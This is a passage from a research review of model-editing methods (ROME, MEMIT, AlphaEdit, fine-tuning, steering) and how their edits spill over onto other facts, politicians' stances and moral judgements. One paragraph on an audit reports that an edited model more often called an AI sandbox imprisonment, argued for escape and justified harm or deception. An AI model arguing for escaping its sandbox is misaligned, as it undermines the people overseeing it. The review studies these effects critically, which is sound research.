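CounterFact's locality questions are about other people, so they cannot show how an edit affects other facts about the edited person. RippleEdits, a test set by Cohen and colleagues, covers those facts. It contains 4,000 edits based on Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples, and uses 54 relations. For each relation, Cohen and colleagues listed by hand the other relations that depend on it and wrote rules for deriving the new answers. For instance, changing someone's mother should also change their siblings and aunts. The researchers tested facts within two steps of the edit, on six criteria.

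The table illustrates each criterion with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The scores are percentages of correct answers on edits to popular subjects (those with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages). The 2023 scores are for GPT-2 XL.

| Criterion | What should hold after the edit | MEMIT, 2023 | MEMIT, 2025 | AlphaEdit, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe's sibling is Prince | 6.7 | 18.8 | 21.0 |
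| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's | 45.2 | 25.6 | 48.2 |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, include Carminowe | 21.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling | 100 | 13.1 | 100 |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | 100 | 7.4 | 100 |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before | 24.3 | 22.0 | 59.7 |

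In the 2023 experiments, average scores over the six criteria ranged from 38% to 66% across the models. Even these averages overstate performance. MEMIT's average on GPT-2 XL is 49.6%, but only about 24% without aliasing and preservation. Cohen and colleagues also left the weights unchanged and started the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact. This scored more than 10 points higher than ROME on GPT-NeoX and 29 points higher on LLaMA. The models could therefore draw many of these inferences when the new fact was in the prompt, but far fewer when it was only in the weights.

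Some ripple effects were harder to achieve when the edited subject was popular. On logical generalization, ROME edits to GPT-J scored 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects have more facts connected to them, so more facts have to change. If so, prominent politicians, whose stances are the best documented, would be among the hardest subjects to edit consistently.

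Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures of ROME on LLaMA and found that the model gave the old answer in only 20.5% of them. In 45% it avoided answering, with phrases such as "a mystery", and in the remaining 34.5% it gave a different wrong answer or produced unrelated text. A model with an edited stance might likewise lose its old reasons without gaining new ones that fit the new stance.

Of the RippleEdits criteria, relation specificity comes closest to testing whether editing one stance disturbs another. Averaged over all three subsets of RippleEdits, GPT-2 answered 37.6% of these questions correctly after ROME edits and 39.1% after MEMIT edits. The test includes only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit, so after either method it got about three in five wrong. On CounterFact, the same two methods lowered GPT-2 XL's locality score by only 1 or 2 points. Part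 of this difference comes from the scoring, since RippleEdits requires the model to write the right answer and CounterFact only compares two probabilities. But we would also expect a difference if facts about the same person share a key and facts about different people mostly don't.

The 2025 scores come from an appendix by Park and colleagues, who tested 100 single edits. They don't name the model used for this test, but their main analyses used Llama 3 8B. AlphaEdit did far better than MEMIT on relation specificity, but it still broke about two in five answers about the edited subject, and it did poorly on logical generalization. Some of the other scores are hard to interpret. An alias should be almost as easy as the original name, so MEMIT's alias score of 13.1% suggests that many of its edits failed outright. RippleEdits has only about one preservation question for every two edits to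 popular subjects, so the preservation scores are based on at most about 50 questions.

Results also depend heavily on how many steps the questions require. *RIPPLECOT* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that ROME edits to the model Vicuna-7B scored 68.7% on RippleEdits but 12.2% on MQuAKE-CF, whose questions each chain two to four facts. A claim that an edit "ripples correctly" therefore means little without the name of the test.

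### Edits follow shared weights

RippleEdits shows that edits carry over unevenly, and Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for the reason in where a model stores related facts. They used gradients to represent storage. For a given question and answer, the gradient lists how a small change in each weight would affect the probability of the answer. If $q_x$ and $a_x$ are the question and answer for one fact and $q_y$ and $a_y$ those for another, the gradient similarity of the two facts is

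$$\text{GradSim}(x,y) = \cos\left(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x),\; \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)\right),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights. The value is close to 1 when the same changes to the weights would make both answers more likely, and close to 0 when the two answers depend on different weights.

Qin and colleagues tested ROME and MEMIT on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. Edits carried over better to related facts whose gradients were more similar to those of the edited fact, with correlations of up to 0.85. Gradient similarity does not depend on logic, so an edit can spread to an unrelated or contradictory item that the model stores in similar weights, and can fail to spread to an item that means the same thing.

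They found edits that spread too far and edits that did not spread far enough. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the plain and negated sentences were very similar, and the edit raised the probability of "Syria" in both almost in proportion. When asked which language DiCaprio speaks, the models tended to answer "Syria" instead of "Arabic". By contrast, in Baichuan, a model trained on Chinese and English, the gradients for the same fact in the two languages had a similarity near zero, and an edit made in one language mostly failed to reach the other.

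The link to keys becomes clear inside a single edited layer. Counting only the subject's last token, the gradient with respect to the matrix $W$ is $gk^T$, where $k$ is the key and $g$ is the direction in which the layer's output would have to move to make the answer more likely. The similarity of two such gradients is then a product:

$$\cos\left(g_xk_x^T,\; g_yk_y^T\right) = \cos(g_x, g_y)\cdot\cos(k_x, k_y).$$

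For two questions that name the same politician before the issue, the second factor is 1. The first factor depends on whether the same change in the output favours the answer on both issues. This seems likely when the answer is "supports" both times.

Qin and colleagues did not test stances, and their evidence is a correlation. They found no significant correlation on preservation and relation specificity, the two criteria under which answers should stay the same. Gradient similarity therefore indicates which related answers an intended change will reach, but nobody has shown that it predicts spillover onto a politician's other positions. The negation result is a reason to include negated questions in a stance test, because an edit that makes "opposes" more likely however the question is worded has changed little more than a word association.

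### What carries over to opinions

Several of the six criteria apply directly to a politician's recorded stance. For Subject aliasing, the question refers to Harris as "the former vice president". For Compositionality II, it asks about the position of the Democratic candidate in 2024, so the model must first identify her. Preservation suits moral judgements, since a model edited to call cheating on an exam creative should still be able to call it dishonest.

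Opinions have no equivalent list of dependencies. Cohen and colleagues could write down that a person's siblings depend on who their mother is because family relations follow fixed rules, but opinions follow no such rules, and Wikidata has no entries from which to derive any. Even for facts, Cohen and colleagues concede that it is unclear how to determine automatically what an edit should affect. The working standard avoids this problem by stipulating that every other issue is out of scope. In effect, this extends relation specificity to all of a person's other stances, and relation-specific locality scores come closer to that standard than CounterFact does.

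RippleEdits also discards questions that the model answered wrongly before the edit, which requires knowing the correct answers. A senator's speeches and votes show the senator's stance, but a model's own view of a town or a vaccine has no correct answer, so the edited model's answers can only be compared with what the unedited model would have said.

Park and colleagues faced a similar difficulty with zsRE, a collection of factual questions that models tend to answer in full sentences. They checked whether the edited model's reply began with exactly the same tokens as the unedited model's. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to GPT-J, 94.4% of replies had the same first token as before, but only 41.6% had the same first four. A matching first token is weak evidence because it often carries no information. For example, Llama 3 began 4,902 of its 19,086 replies with "the".

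Exact matching has the opposite fault in longer texts, where it counts every harmless rephrasing as damage. A reply that supports a stance with evidence takes several sentences, and the same unedited model may write mostly different sentences each time. A fair test has to compare meanings, which in practice requires people or another language model as judges. It should also measure how much the unedited model's replies differ from one another, and count only the difference beyond that as an effect of the edit.

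Locality scores also depend on which neighbours are tested. CounterFact takes them from a database by a fixed rule, but someone testing an edited opinion has to decide which other opinions are close. Locality will look excellent if the neighbours of a stance on gun control are questions about astronomy. Testing too few neighbours can also make locality look better than it is. Suppose an edit to Harris's stance changes the position that the model attributes to one in ten other politicians. A test of five randomly chosen politicians has a 59% chance of including none of those affected, and a test of twenty has a 12% chance. The uneven overlaps between keys that Hu and colleagues measured make it plausible that an edit would affect some politicians and not others.

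### Good scores that mean little

A locality score can also miss damage to facts that the test questions cover. Park and colleagues scored the same edited models in two ways after 1,000 CounterFact edits made in batches of 100. The first method, the usual one, compared the probabilities of the old and new answers. The second checked whether the model generated the correct answer for the neighbouring subject, and included only facts that the unedited model had answered correctly in the same way. They also measured general capability as the average score on MMLU and five language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

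| Model | Method | Locality by probability (%) | Locality by generated text (%) | General capability, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | MEMIT | 71.1 | 28.2 | 63.4, 60.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | AlphaEdit | 72.7 | 31.0 | 63.4, 62.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MEMIT | 75.8 | 9.2 | 28.9, 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | AlphaEdit | 80.3 | 43.4 | 28.9, 28.1 |

MEMIT preserved about three quarters of the neighbouring facts in Qwen2.5 by the usual measure, which compares the probabilities of two answers, but fewer than one in ten when the model had to write the answers. An edited model that writes that Montesquieu's native language was Latin fails the written test, but it can still pass the probability test because "French" may remain more likely than "English". Park and colleagues' own method, SUIT, held up much better after 1,000 edits, but after 5,000 edits to Llama 3 its locality was 83.2% by probability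 and 19.5% by generated text.

Comparing two probabilities is also misleading for stances, because a large shift can leave their order unchanged and there is often no third answer that would show the damage. If an edit lowers the probability of "supports" from 95% to 55% for every other politician in a test, the locality score is still 100%. Reporting the average change in probability would show the shift.

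The capability scores in the table are even less informative about locality. MEMIT lowered Llama 3's general capability by less than 3 points while destroying more than 70% of the neighbouring facts. Qwen2.5's capability score rose as its locality collapsed. Papers on editing often report that scores in mathematics or general knowledge held steady, but steady scores do not show that the edit left everything else unchanged, including the model's opinions.

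A steady MMLU score is very weak evidence that an edit has preserved a model's opinions, because no question on algebra or grammar depends on anyone's position on gun control. ROME and related methods also tie each edit to a name, which capability questions rarely contain. An edit could therefore reverse every stance the model attributes to Harris without lowering its mathematics score. A large fall on MMLU does indicate broad damage, which is likely to affect opinions too, but only questions about opinions can show that they have survived.

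### An audit of free text

Even questions about opinions can miss a change if they allow only one-word answers. The clearest evidence comes from Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. They used ROME to make ten factual edits to Llama 3 8B, one after another, and compared the result with the unedited model. None of the edits concerned an opinion. For example, one gave Tirana as the place where Abel Seyler died, and another gave Tajikistan as the place where Mohammad Naseem died.

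The standard scores showed little sign of a problem. Efficacy rose from 0.358 to 0.983, and locality on similar subjects was 0.803. Pope and colleagues also used Persona, a collection of statements in 135 categories such as agreeableness, desire for power and support for gun rights. Agreement with these statements is usually scored by comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first word of a reply. On average, the edits changed this score by only about 0.015 per category.

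Pope and colleagues then had both models write open-ended replies of up to 112 tokens. The prompts came from Persona, TruthfulQA (817 questions that invite common misconceptions) and BOLD (the openings of Wikipedia sentences about people, professions, religions and politics). They grouped the prompts by topic. For each group, GPT-5 read 20 replies from each model and wrote a short description of how the two models' replies differed.

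Pope and colleagues next tested whether the description held for replies that had not been given to GPT-5. A second language model, from the Qwen family, received the description and one reply at a time, with no label showing which model had written the reply. It rated from 0 to 100 how well the reply fitted each model, making 200 ratings per description. The researchers kept a description only if the ratings separated the two models better than chance, after a correction for the number of descriptions tested. They report this separation as an AUC, the probability that the Qwen model ranks a random pair of replies, one from each model, in the right order, where guessing would give 0.5.

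On average over three runs, 41 of the 135 descriptions from Persona passed, as did 37 of 50 from BOLD and about 13 of 15 from TruthfulQA. GPT-5 then summarized the descriptions that passed into themes. The edited model often turned a prompt into a questionnaire or a diagnosis. It shifted to politics and human rights in Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, whatever the topic. It was also more likely to endorse dominance and maximizing utility, and to justify harm or deception.

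The evidence for the change of topic is good. In one group of BOLD prompts about entertainers, the unedited model mostly wrote about film and television careers, while the edited model described the same people as exiles, political prisoners and assassination victims. This description had an AUC of 0.877 on that group and 0.555 on other groups, so it is specific to entertainers, but similar drift appeared in many groups. Pope and colleagues attribute the drift to the content of the edits, such as the mention of Tirana. That is plausible but untested, because they did not compare these edits with ones that had other targets, such as Brazilian cities.

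The evidence for the ethical drift is much weaker. According to one description, when the topic was an AI escaping a sandbox (a closed testing environment), the unedited model treated the sandbox as a technical safety measure, while the edited model more often described it as imprisonment and argued for escape. The AUC was 0.584, meaning the judge put about 58 pairs in 100 in the right order. On other groups of prompts, the AUC was 0.492, no better than guessing. The other published examples of this kind had AUCs of about 0.58 to 0.61.

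Each description also combines several differences, so passing the test does not confirm every part of it. A judge might recognize the edited model by its religious or psychological vocabulary without using the claim about deception. Pope and colleagues did not test the themes statistically. The edited model also repeated and contradicted itself more often, and a less coherent model might endorse more alarming statements without any consistent change in its values.

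The number of descriptions that pass depends considerably on the judge. An average of 29 descriptions per prompt collection passed with Qwen, 17 with GPT-5 nano and 14 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In a separate test with Gemini as the judge, only 9 of the 135 Persona descriptions passed. The judges agreed more closely about which descriptions were strongest for BOLD, where the change of topic was most obvious, than for Persona, which supplied most of the evidence on ethics.

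The procedure does not seem to report false differences readily. Pope and colleagues also applied it to a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, and none of the 135 Persona descriptions passed. All three runs in the study audited the same ten edits, so the results cannot separate ROME's general effects from the effects of those particular edits.

Despite these weaknesses, the audit shows that a model can agree with almost the same statements as before and still write about them quite differently. The audit's success also depends on its prompts. In another experiment, Pope and colleagues instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas and checked whether the procedure could identify the persona from replies on the other 35 topics. It succeeded on 65% of those topics on average, but on only 46% for a supporter of gun rights and 42% for someone who thinks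 abortion should be illegal, because these views appeared mainly when a prompt came close to the issue. An audit with general prompts could therefore miss an edited stance on guns, and would be even more likely to miss a small spillover onto policing, unless some prompts raised those subjects directly.

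## Editing the recorded stances of public figures

Cao and colleagues changed models' record of one politician's stance on one issue, then asked the models directly about that politician's other stances and about other politicians' stances on the same issue. Questions that name the person before the issue share a key, so editing one of a person's stances is predicted to disturb the others. Their test set, Factual Opinion Editing with Evidence (FOE), directly tests this prediction.

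### The stances and the scoring

The stances come from OnTheIssues, a website that summarizes American public figures' positions from their speeches, votes and policy decisions. These summaries are inferences and can be rough. According to the site's *About our methodology*, written for a different quiz, the editors use keywords to match quotes, signed documents and votes to answers, then assign the answer with the most citations. In that quiz, a politician's use of the word "illegals" counts as support for deporting all illegal immigrants.

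Cao and colleagues kept only stances that their two test models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, already identified correctly in a multiple-choice question. This left 2,178 stances in 19 issue categories, held by 261 people with 2 to 15 stances each. The target of each edit is a whole sentence stating the opposite stance, such as "Donald Trump supports 'Higher taxes on the wealthy'".

GPT-4.1 scores the edited model's replies from 0 to 2 against the stance being tested. For efficacy, this is the new stance. For locality, it is the original stance on the other issue or of the other politician, so a high locality score means little spillover. A reply scores 2 if it clearly states the tested stance and supports it with consistent evidence from a named source. It scores 1 if it states the stance but gives no evidence, unsourced evidence or evidence for the opposite view. It scores 0 if it gives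 a different stance, no stance or unreadable text. GPT-4.1 is instructed to ignore whether the evidence is true.

The average score bounds the share of replies that stated the stance. If a share $p_1$ of replies earns 1 and a share $p_2$ earns 2, the average is $m = p_1 + 2p_2$, so the share that states the stance, $p_1 + p_2$, lies between $m/2$ and $m$. For example, an average of 0.08 means that between 4% and 8% of replies clearly stated it. Missing evidence alone cannot produce such a low average, because a reply that gives the original stance without evidence still earns 1.

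### Spillover onto other issues and other people

Cao and colleagues compared eight methods, including ROME. Four others train the model further. FT-M trains one layer, LoRA and AdaLoRA train small matrices added to the model's weights, and DPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The remaining three, ActAdd, CAA and BiPO, are forms of activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations while it answers, without changing its weights.

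| Method | Llama: new stance | Llama: same figure, other issues | Llama: same issue, other figures | Mistral: new stance | Mistral: same figure, other issues | Mistral: same issue, other figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 1.73 | 1.74 | 0.03 | 1.42 | 1.46 |
| ROME | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 1.30 | 0.07 | 1.14 |
| FT-M | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 1.09 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1.09 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
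| AdaLoRA | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 1.03 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| DPO | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| ActAdd | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| CAA | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 1.09 | 1.04 |
| BiPO | 0.54 | 1.26 | 1.09 | 0.09 | 1.43 | 1.37 |

ROME lowered the same-figure score from 1.73 to 0.08 on Llama and from 1.42 to 0.07 on Mistral. On Llama, this means at least 86% of replies gave the politician's recorded stance on another issue before the edit, and at most 8% did afterward. This would be hard to defend as a sensible revision of beliefs, since one surprising position is no reason to discard nearly all of the politician's other positions.

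The edits damaged other politicians' stances less. On Llama, the same-issue score fell from 1.74 to 0.75, so between 38% and 75% of replies still gave the original stance. On Mistral, it fell from 1.46 to 1.14, and the whole drop could come from replies that kept the stance but lost the evidence. The large gap between the two kinds of question is expected from the shared key. The damage to other politicians' stances on Llama also fits the weaker prediction that similar subjects have partly overlapping keys.

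Factual edits to the same two models show a similar pattern. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, measured how often an edited model gave the edit's target a higher probability than the correct answer to a different question. After ROME edits to Llama, the rate rose from 2% to 57% on other questions about the same subject, and from 10% to 16% on the same question about other subjects.

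The gap is even wider in GPT-J, an older model. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the model rated the correct answer as more likely than the edit's target. For other facts about the edited subject, editing with ROME reduced this share from 79.7% to 11.9%. For facts about other subjects, the share fell only from 82.4% to 79.5%. In one example, an edited model gives New York as the colour of the Eiffel Tower. Facts that call for a different type of answer from the edit's target are therefore less protected than one might expect.

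Wang and colleagues found that later layers often fail to select only the information relevant to the question, because some attention heads, which copy information between tokens, give too much weight to the edited name. The more this attention increased, the more likely the model was to answer an unrelated question with the edit's target. When the researchers replaced the edited model's attention weights in ten consecutive layers with the unedited model's, the probability of the wrong answer fell by 54% on one type of test and 90% on another.

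A same-figure score near zero shows that the model no longer reports the original stance, but not that it now reports the opposite one. If an edit made the model reply that Kamala Harris opposes everything, its replies about issues she already opposed would still score at least 1. ROME's average of 0.08 is too low for its edits to have had this effect often, unless the test included almost none of these issues.

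More likely, the edited model often repeats the target sentence. If asked for Harris's view of LGBTQ rights, it might reply that she opposes higher taxes on the wealthy, which would score 0 whatever her recorded view is. Because the target names both the issue and the stance, the search for a new value vector may find one that makes the model produce the whole sentence. This is a guess, since Cao and colleagues do not break down the replies that scored 0, but counting replies that mention the edited issue would be an easy test.

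Fine-tuning was less selective than ROME. After LoRA edits to Llama, at most 4% of replies about the same politician on another issue gave the original stance, as did at most 1% of replies about another politician on the edited issue. FT-M and AdaLoRA did about as badly. ROME is designed to change the layer's output mainly for one name. Ordinary training has no such restriction and can tie the new sentence to the wording of the question. In Ye and colleagues' factual test on Llama, fine-tuned models likewise favoured the edit's target on 88% of other questions about the subject and 92% of questions about other subjects.

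Activation steering seems to have much better locality, mainly because it often failed to change the stance at all. BiPO left Mistral's locality scores almost intact, at 1.43 and 1.37, but its efficacy score was only 0.09. On Llama, however, it achieved about half of ROME's efficacy score and did far less damage. ActAdd on Llama had low efficacy and still did serious damage. Cao and colleagues suggest that one pair of opposing sentences is too little to determine a reliable steering direction.

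Edits whose target included matching evidence had better locality than plain ROME edits, scoring 0.29 for the same figure and 1.46 for the same issue on Llama. The same-figure score still means that at most 29% of replies gave the original stance. Yet after these edits Llama solved 84.0% of a sample of school mathematics problems, the same as before.

### A new stance with the old reasons

Under the working standard, an edited stance should also carry over to the reasons the model gives for it. ROME's efficacy score of 0.99 on Llama shows that this rarely happened. One edit, for example, changed Harris's recorded stance to support for an absolute right to gun ownership. The edited Llama stated this in one sentence and stopped. Mistral also stated it, but called the statement a bit misleading and described a bill to ban assault weapons that it said Harris had co-authored.

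Mistral did somewhat better overall. Its average of 1.30 means that at least 30% of replies earned the full 2 points by supporting the new stance with consistent evidence. The score measures only whether the evidence fits the stance, and evidence for a counterfactual stance is often invented.

The weakness is clearer when the model has to consider evidence before it answers. After a ROME edit, Llama picked the new stance in 94.5% of plain multiple-choice questions, but in only 33.0% when it had to analyse the evidence briefly before choosing. On Mistral, ROME's score fell from 86.0% to 46.4%. The drop was proportionally larger for fine-tuning on Llama, where FT-M fell from 81.7% to 9.1% and LoRA from 60.6% to 1.0%.

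Part of this drop comes from stricter grading, because the second version counts an answer as correct only if the analysis also supports it with sourced evidence. Llama may therefore have chosen the new stance more than 33.0% of the time but failed when its analysis was vague. Even so, a model that had consistently absorbed the new stance would pass both versions.

The old stance can also return when the user brings it up. Cao and colleagues tested this by describing the original stance as well documented and asking the model why it now suggests the opposite. FT-M's score on Llama fell to 0.48, about half its efficacy score. They say edited models generally tend to revert, but ROME's score on Llama fell only slightly, from 0.99 to 0.91. The questions also mention the new stance, which may help the model keep it.

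Repeated challenges had a stronger effect. In conversations with Llama after ROME edits whose target included evidence, the score fell from 1.71 to 0.65 after one challenge and to 0 after a second. Cao and colleagues point out that some of this drop may be sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to give way to an insistent user. The experiment does not include an unedited model's replies to false challenges, which would show how much of it is.

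Research on factual edits suggests that the old answer remains available after an edit. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, edited Llama 3 8B and then put text that recalled the old answer before the test question. When this text was an encyclopedia summary of the old answer, the model returned to that answer in 55% of cases after ROME edits, 53% after MEMIT edits and 73% after AlphaEdit edits. These rates overstate how often edited models revert in general, because Xie and colleagues built the test from cases where this had already happened.

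The analysis of the model's internal states showed that, at the edited name, the new answer stayed ahead of the old one in the early layers, although the added text weakened it. The old answer came in later, through particular attention heads that bring information to the end of the question and that ROME does not change. A model that begins its answer by recalling a politician's votes and speeches may therefore bring back the old stance through its own text.

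### Spreading too far and not far enough

An edit can wipe out a politician's stance on LGBTQ rights (spillover) and still fail to change the reasons for the stance on taxes (a missing ripple effect), and one flaw can cause both failures. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) calls this flaw "editing overfit". Editing methods mostly reward the model for producing the target in response to the edited question, and the easiest way to do that may be to link the target to a few words in the question. If the link is to Harris's name, the new sentence will appear in answers to other questions about her. The link also contains no votes, speeches or arguments, so it gives the model no new reasons for the stance.

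Zhang and colleagues demonstrated both failures in GPT-J. After ROME edits, the average probability of the edit's target rose from 0.6% to 54% on other questions about the same subject, and from 0.3% to 41% on questions that required a further step of reasoning from the new fact. The target was the wrong answer in both cases. For instance, a model edited to make Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft might answer "Steve Jobs" when asked which college Microsoft's founder attended. On the questions that required further reasoning, the probability of the correct answer also rose, but only from 5% to 18%.

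Ye and colleagues' more recent results complicate this account. They asked edited models multi-step questions in ordinary chat messages and let the models reply freely. A language model then scored how well each reply agreed with the new fact, and the researchers converted the scores to a 0–100 scale. ROME edits scored 55 on Llama and 65 on Mistral, compared with 3 and 5 for the unedited models. Poor ripple effects therefore come partly from making models complete a sentence without room to reason. The same edited models still had severe spillover onto other questions about the subject.

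Yet letting Llama reason lowered its score on stances, probably because of the order of the steps. To find the college of Microsoft's founder, a model can first recall who the founder is, which is the edited fact, and then look up that person's college, which the edit has not changed. In Ye and colleagues' tests of a newer model, Qwen3.5 9B, 81% of the correct replies after ROME edits followed this order. When Llama weighs the evidence on a politician's stance, it starts from the votes and speeches, which still support the old stance, and reaches the edited conclusion last.

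If this explanation is right, an edited stance will carry over more easily to its consequences than to its grounds. After an edit that makes Harris an opponent of gun control, a model could correctly infer that she would vote against a gun control bill and still describe her as a longtime advocate of such bills. FOE tests a stance's grounds but not its consequences, so it cannot confirm that an edit carries over to the consequences.

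### How far the results extend

FOE's locality results are hard to generalize. All its standard questions name the politician before the issue, and questions that mention the issue first might show less spillover. The published scores also average over all issues, so they don't show whether editing a stance on guns affects policing more than trade. ROME's same-figure scores are so close to zero that how closely two issues are related can matter little, but it could matter a great deal for a method with less spillover.

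The scoring seems reliable where people have checked it. Members of the research team read replies to the efficacy question for 200 edits to Llama and agreed with GPT-4.1 on every reply after plain ROME and FT-M edits. They did not check locality replies the same way, though it would have been useful to know what the edited models wrote instead of the original stance.

Cao and colleagues made only one edit at a time, so FOE does not test whether several edits to one politician interfere with each other. They also varied the layer that ROME edits in Llama, using a sample of 100 edits. Efficacy scores stayed near 1 from layers 3 to 13 and fell to 0.86 at layer 15. They report no locality scores for these variants, so editing a different layer might reduce the spillover.

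FOE also leaves out MEMIT. Evidence from factual edits gives little reason to expect MEMIT to be safe, but it does not settle whether MEMIT is better or worse than ROME. Ye and colleagues found that Llama favoured the edit's target on 73% of other questions about the same subject after MEMIT edits, compared with 57% after ROME edits. In GPT-J, Wang and colleagues found slightly less damage from MEMIT, which left the correct answer ahead on 17.4% of such questions, compared with 11.9% for ROME. Settings may account for some of the damage, since Ye and colleagues considerably reduced MEMIT's overfitting just by searching for the new value in smaller steps.

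Both models in FOE have only 7 to 8 billion weights and are far less capable than current leading models. Newer training alone does not seem to solve the problem. After ROME edits, Qwen3.5 9B, a newer model of similar size, favoured the target on 67% of other questions about the same subject. But those edits changed facts, and no comparable figures exist for stances in much larger models.

FOE's results also cover only stances that a model attributes to someone else. An edit that makes Llama describe Harris as an opponent of gun control need not change Llama's own answer when a user asks whether gun control is a good idea, because that question does not name her.

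## Editing moral judgements

Moral judgements can't be checked against a public record, so researchers can only compare an edited judgement with the model's other judgements. Two studies have done this, and they seem to disagree about locality. Ripa and Davies changed single judgements and measured almost no change in the model's judgements of other actions. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) report in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* that one edit can shift a model's answers across many moral scenarios.

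### New judgements for 1,200 actions

Ripa and Davies had GPT-4 write the edits for their test set, CounterMoral. For each of four ethical theories, GPT-4 listed 30 broad actions, such as keeping promises, and then ten narrower versions of each. Deontology judges actions by rules, utilitarianism by their effect on everyone's well-being, virtue ethics by the character they reveal, and care ethics by how they respond to other people's needs.

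Each edit replaces a common judgement with an unlikely one. In a virtue ethics example, the edited judgement is that paying for an item someone left behind shows interference instead of generosity. In a care ethics example, making a list of special dates shows redundancy instead of thoughtfulness. Some edits barely change the moral verdict. In one utilitarian example, funding wildlife conservation protects tourism instead of biodiversity, but both are benefits.

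The experiments date from 2024 and mainly used GPT-2 XL, which was already an old model. Ripa and Davies compared ROME with fine-tuning of a single layer, LoRA, and two methods that leave the original weights unchanged, SERAC and IKE. SERAC, the external memory that Mitchell and colleagues introduced, uses a classifier to pass questions within the scope of a stored edit to a second model. IKE puts demonstrations of the edit in the prompt. The table gives averages over the specific actions for all four theories, on a scale from 0 to 1. Lower is better in the last row.

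| Measure | Fine-tuning | LoRA | ROME | SERAC | IKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Generalization, reworded verb phrase | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Generalization, reworded action | 0.16 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Probability change on neighbouring actions | 0.0005 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 | 0.0000 | 0.0027 |

ROME edits nearly always held when the verb phrase was reworded, for example from "cheating demonstrates" to "cheating exemplifies", but mostly failed when the action was reworded. Ripa and Davies point out that the action is the subject of the edit, so a prompt that rewords it no longer contains the subject. One would expect this pattern from ROME, which locates an edit by the key at the subject's last token. IKE, which has no such key, did better on reworded actions than on reworded verb phrases.

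Some of the reworded actions are also unfair tests. One suggested rewording of cheating on an exam is "committing academic dishonesty", which contains the judgement that the edit is meant to remove. Another, "bending the rules during an exam", describes something milder than cheating. Rewording an action can change its moral character, whereas a person's alias still refers to the same person. A model that does not apply the new judgement to "academic dishonesty" may therefore be responding appropriately to the wording. However, LoRA scored 0.86 on the same prompts, so flawed prompts cannot explain most of ROME's failure.

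Ripa and Davies suggest, based on LoRA's lead, that models may spread moral reasoning more widely across their weights than factual knowledge. The experiment gives little support for this, because it includes no factual edits for comparison and ROME scored poorly on exactly the prompts that don't contain the edit's subject. A factual edit would probably score poorly too if every test question described its subject in new words.

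Two smaller experiments gave only slightly different results. With 30 broad actions per theory, ROME's score on reworded actions was 0.30 in GPT-2 XL and 0.47 in Llama 2 7B, while its score on reworded verb phrases stayed at about 0.8 in both. MEMIT made 300 specific edits to GPT-2 XL at once and did about as well as ROME had with single edits, scoring 0.93 on efficacy, 0.80 on reworded verb phrases and 0.26 on reworded actions.

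### Why locality looked perfect

CounterMoral's locality prompts keep the verb phrase and change the action. In one example, an edit makes the model describe stealing from a store as "social rebellion" instead of "criminal activity". The locality prompts for this edit include embezzling company funds and evading taxes, which the model should still describe as criminal activity.

Ripa and Davies first used the standard locality measure from EasyEdit, a software library for model editing. It checks whether the edited model gives the same answer as before, and it returned identical scores in every comparison. This is suspicious because methods such as LoRA and SERAC work very differently. One possible reason is that the most likely word after "is seen as" is often "a", with or without an edit. The code might also have been faulty, since Ripa and Davies had already dropped the editing method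 MEND over a suspected error in the same library.

They replaced the measure with the average size of the change in a judgement's probability:

$$\left|P^*(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x)\right|,$$

where $x$ is a neighbouring prompt, $y$ is the judgement, and $P$ and $P^*$ are the predictions of the unedited and edited models. This produced the tiny numbers in the last row of the table.

How much these scores mean depends on whether $y$ is the old judgement or the new one, which is unclear from the paper. If $y$ is the new judgement, the result is evidence of locality, because the probability of "social rebellion" had plenty of room to rise and did not. If $y$ is the old judgement, the score could hardly have been large. A model can complete "embezzling funds is seen as" in many reasonable ways, so "criminal activity" may start with a very low probability, and a probability of 0.001 cannot fall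 by more than 0.001. Even on factual questions about other subjects, with a single right answer, Zhang and colleagues found that unedited GPT-2 XL gave that answer an average probability of only 6.4%.

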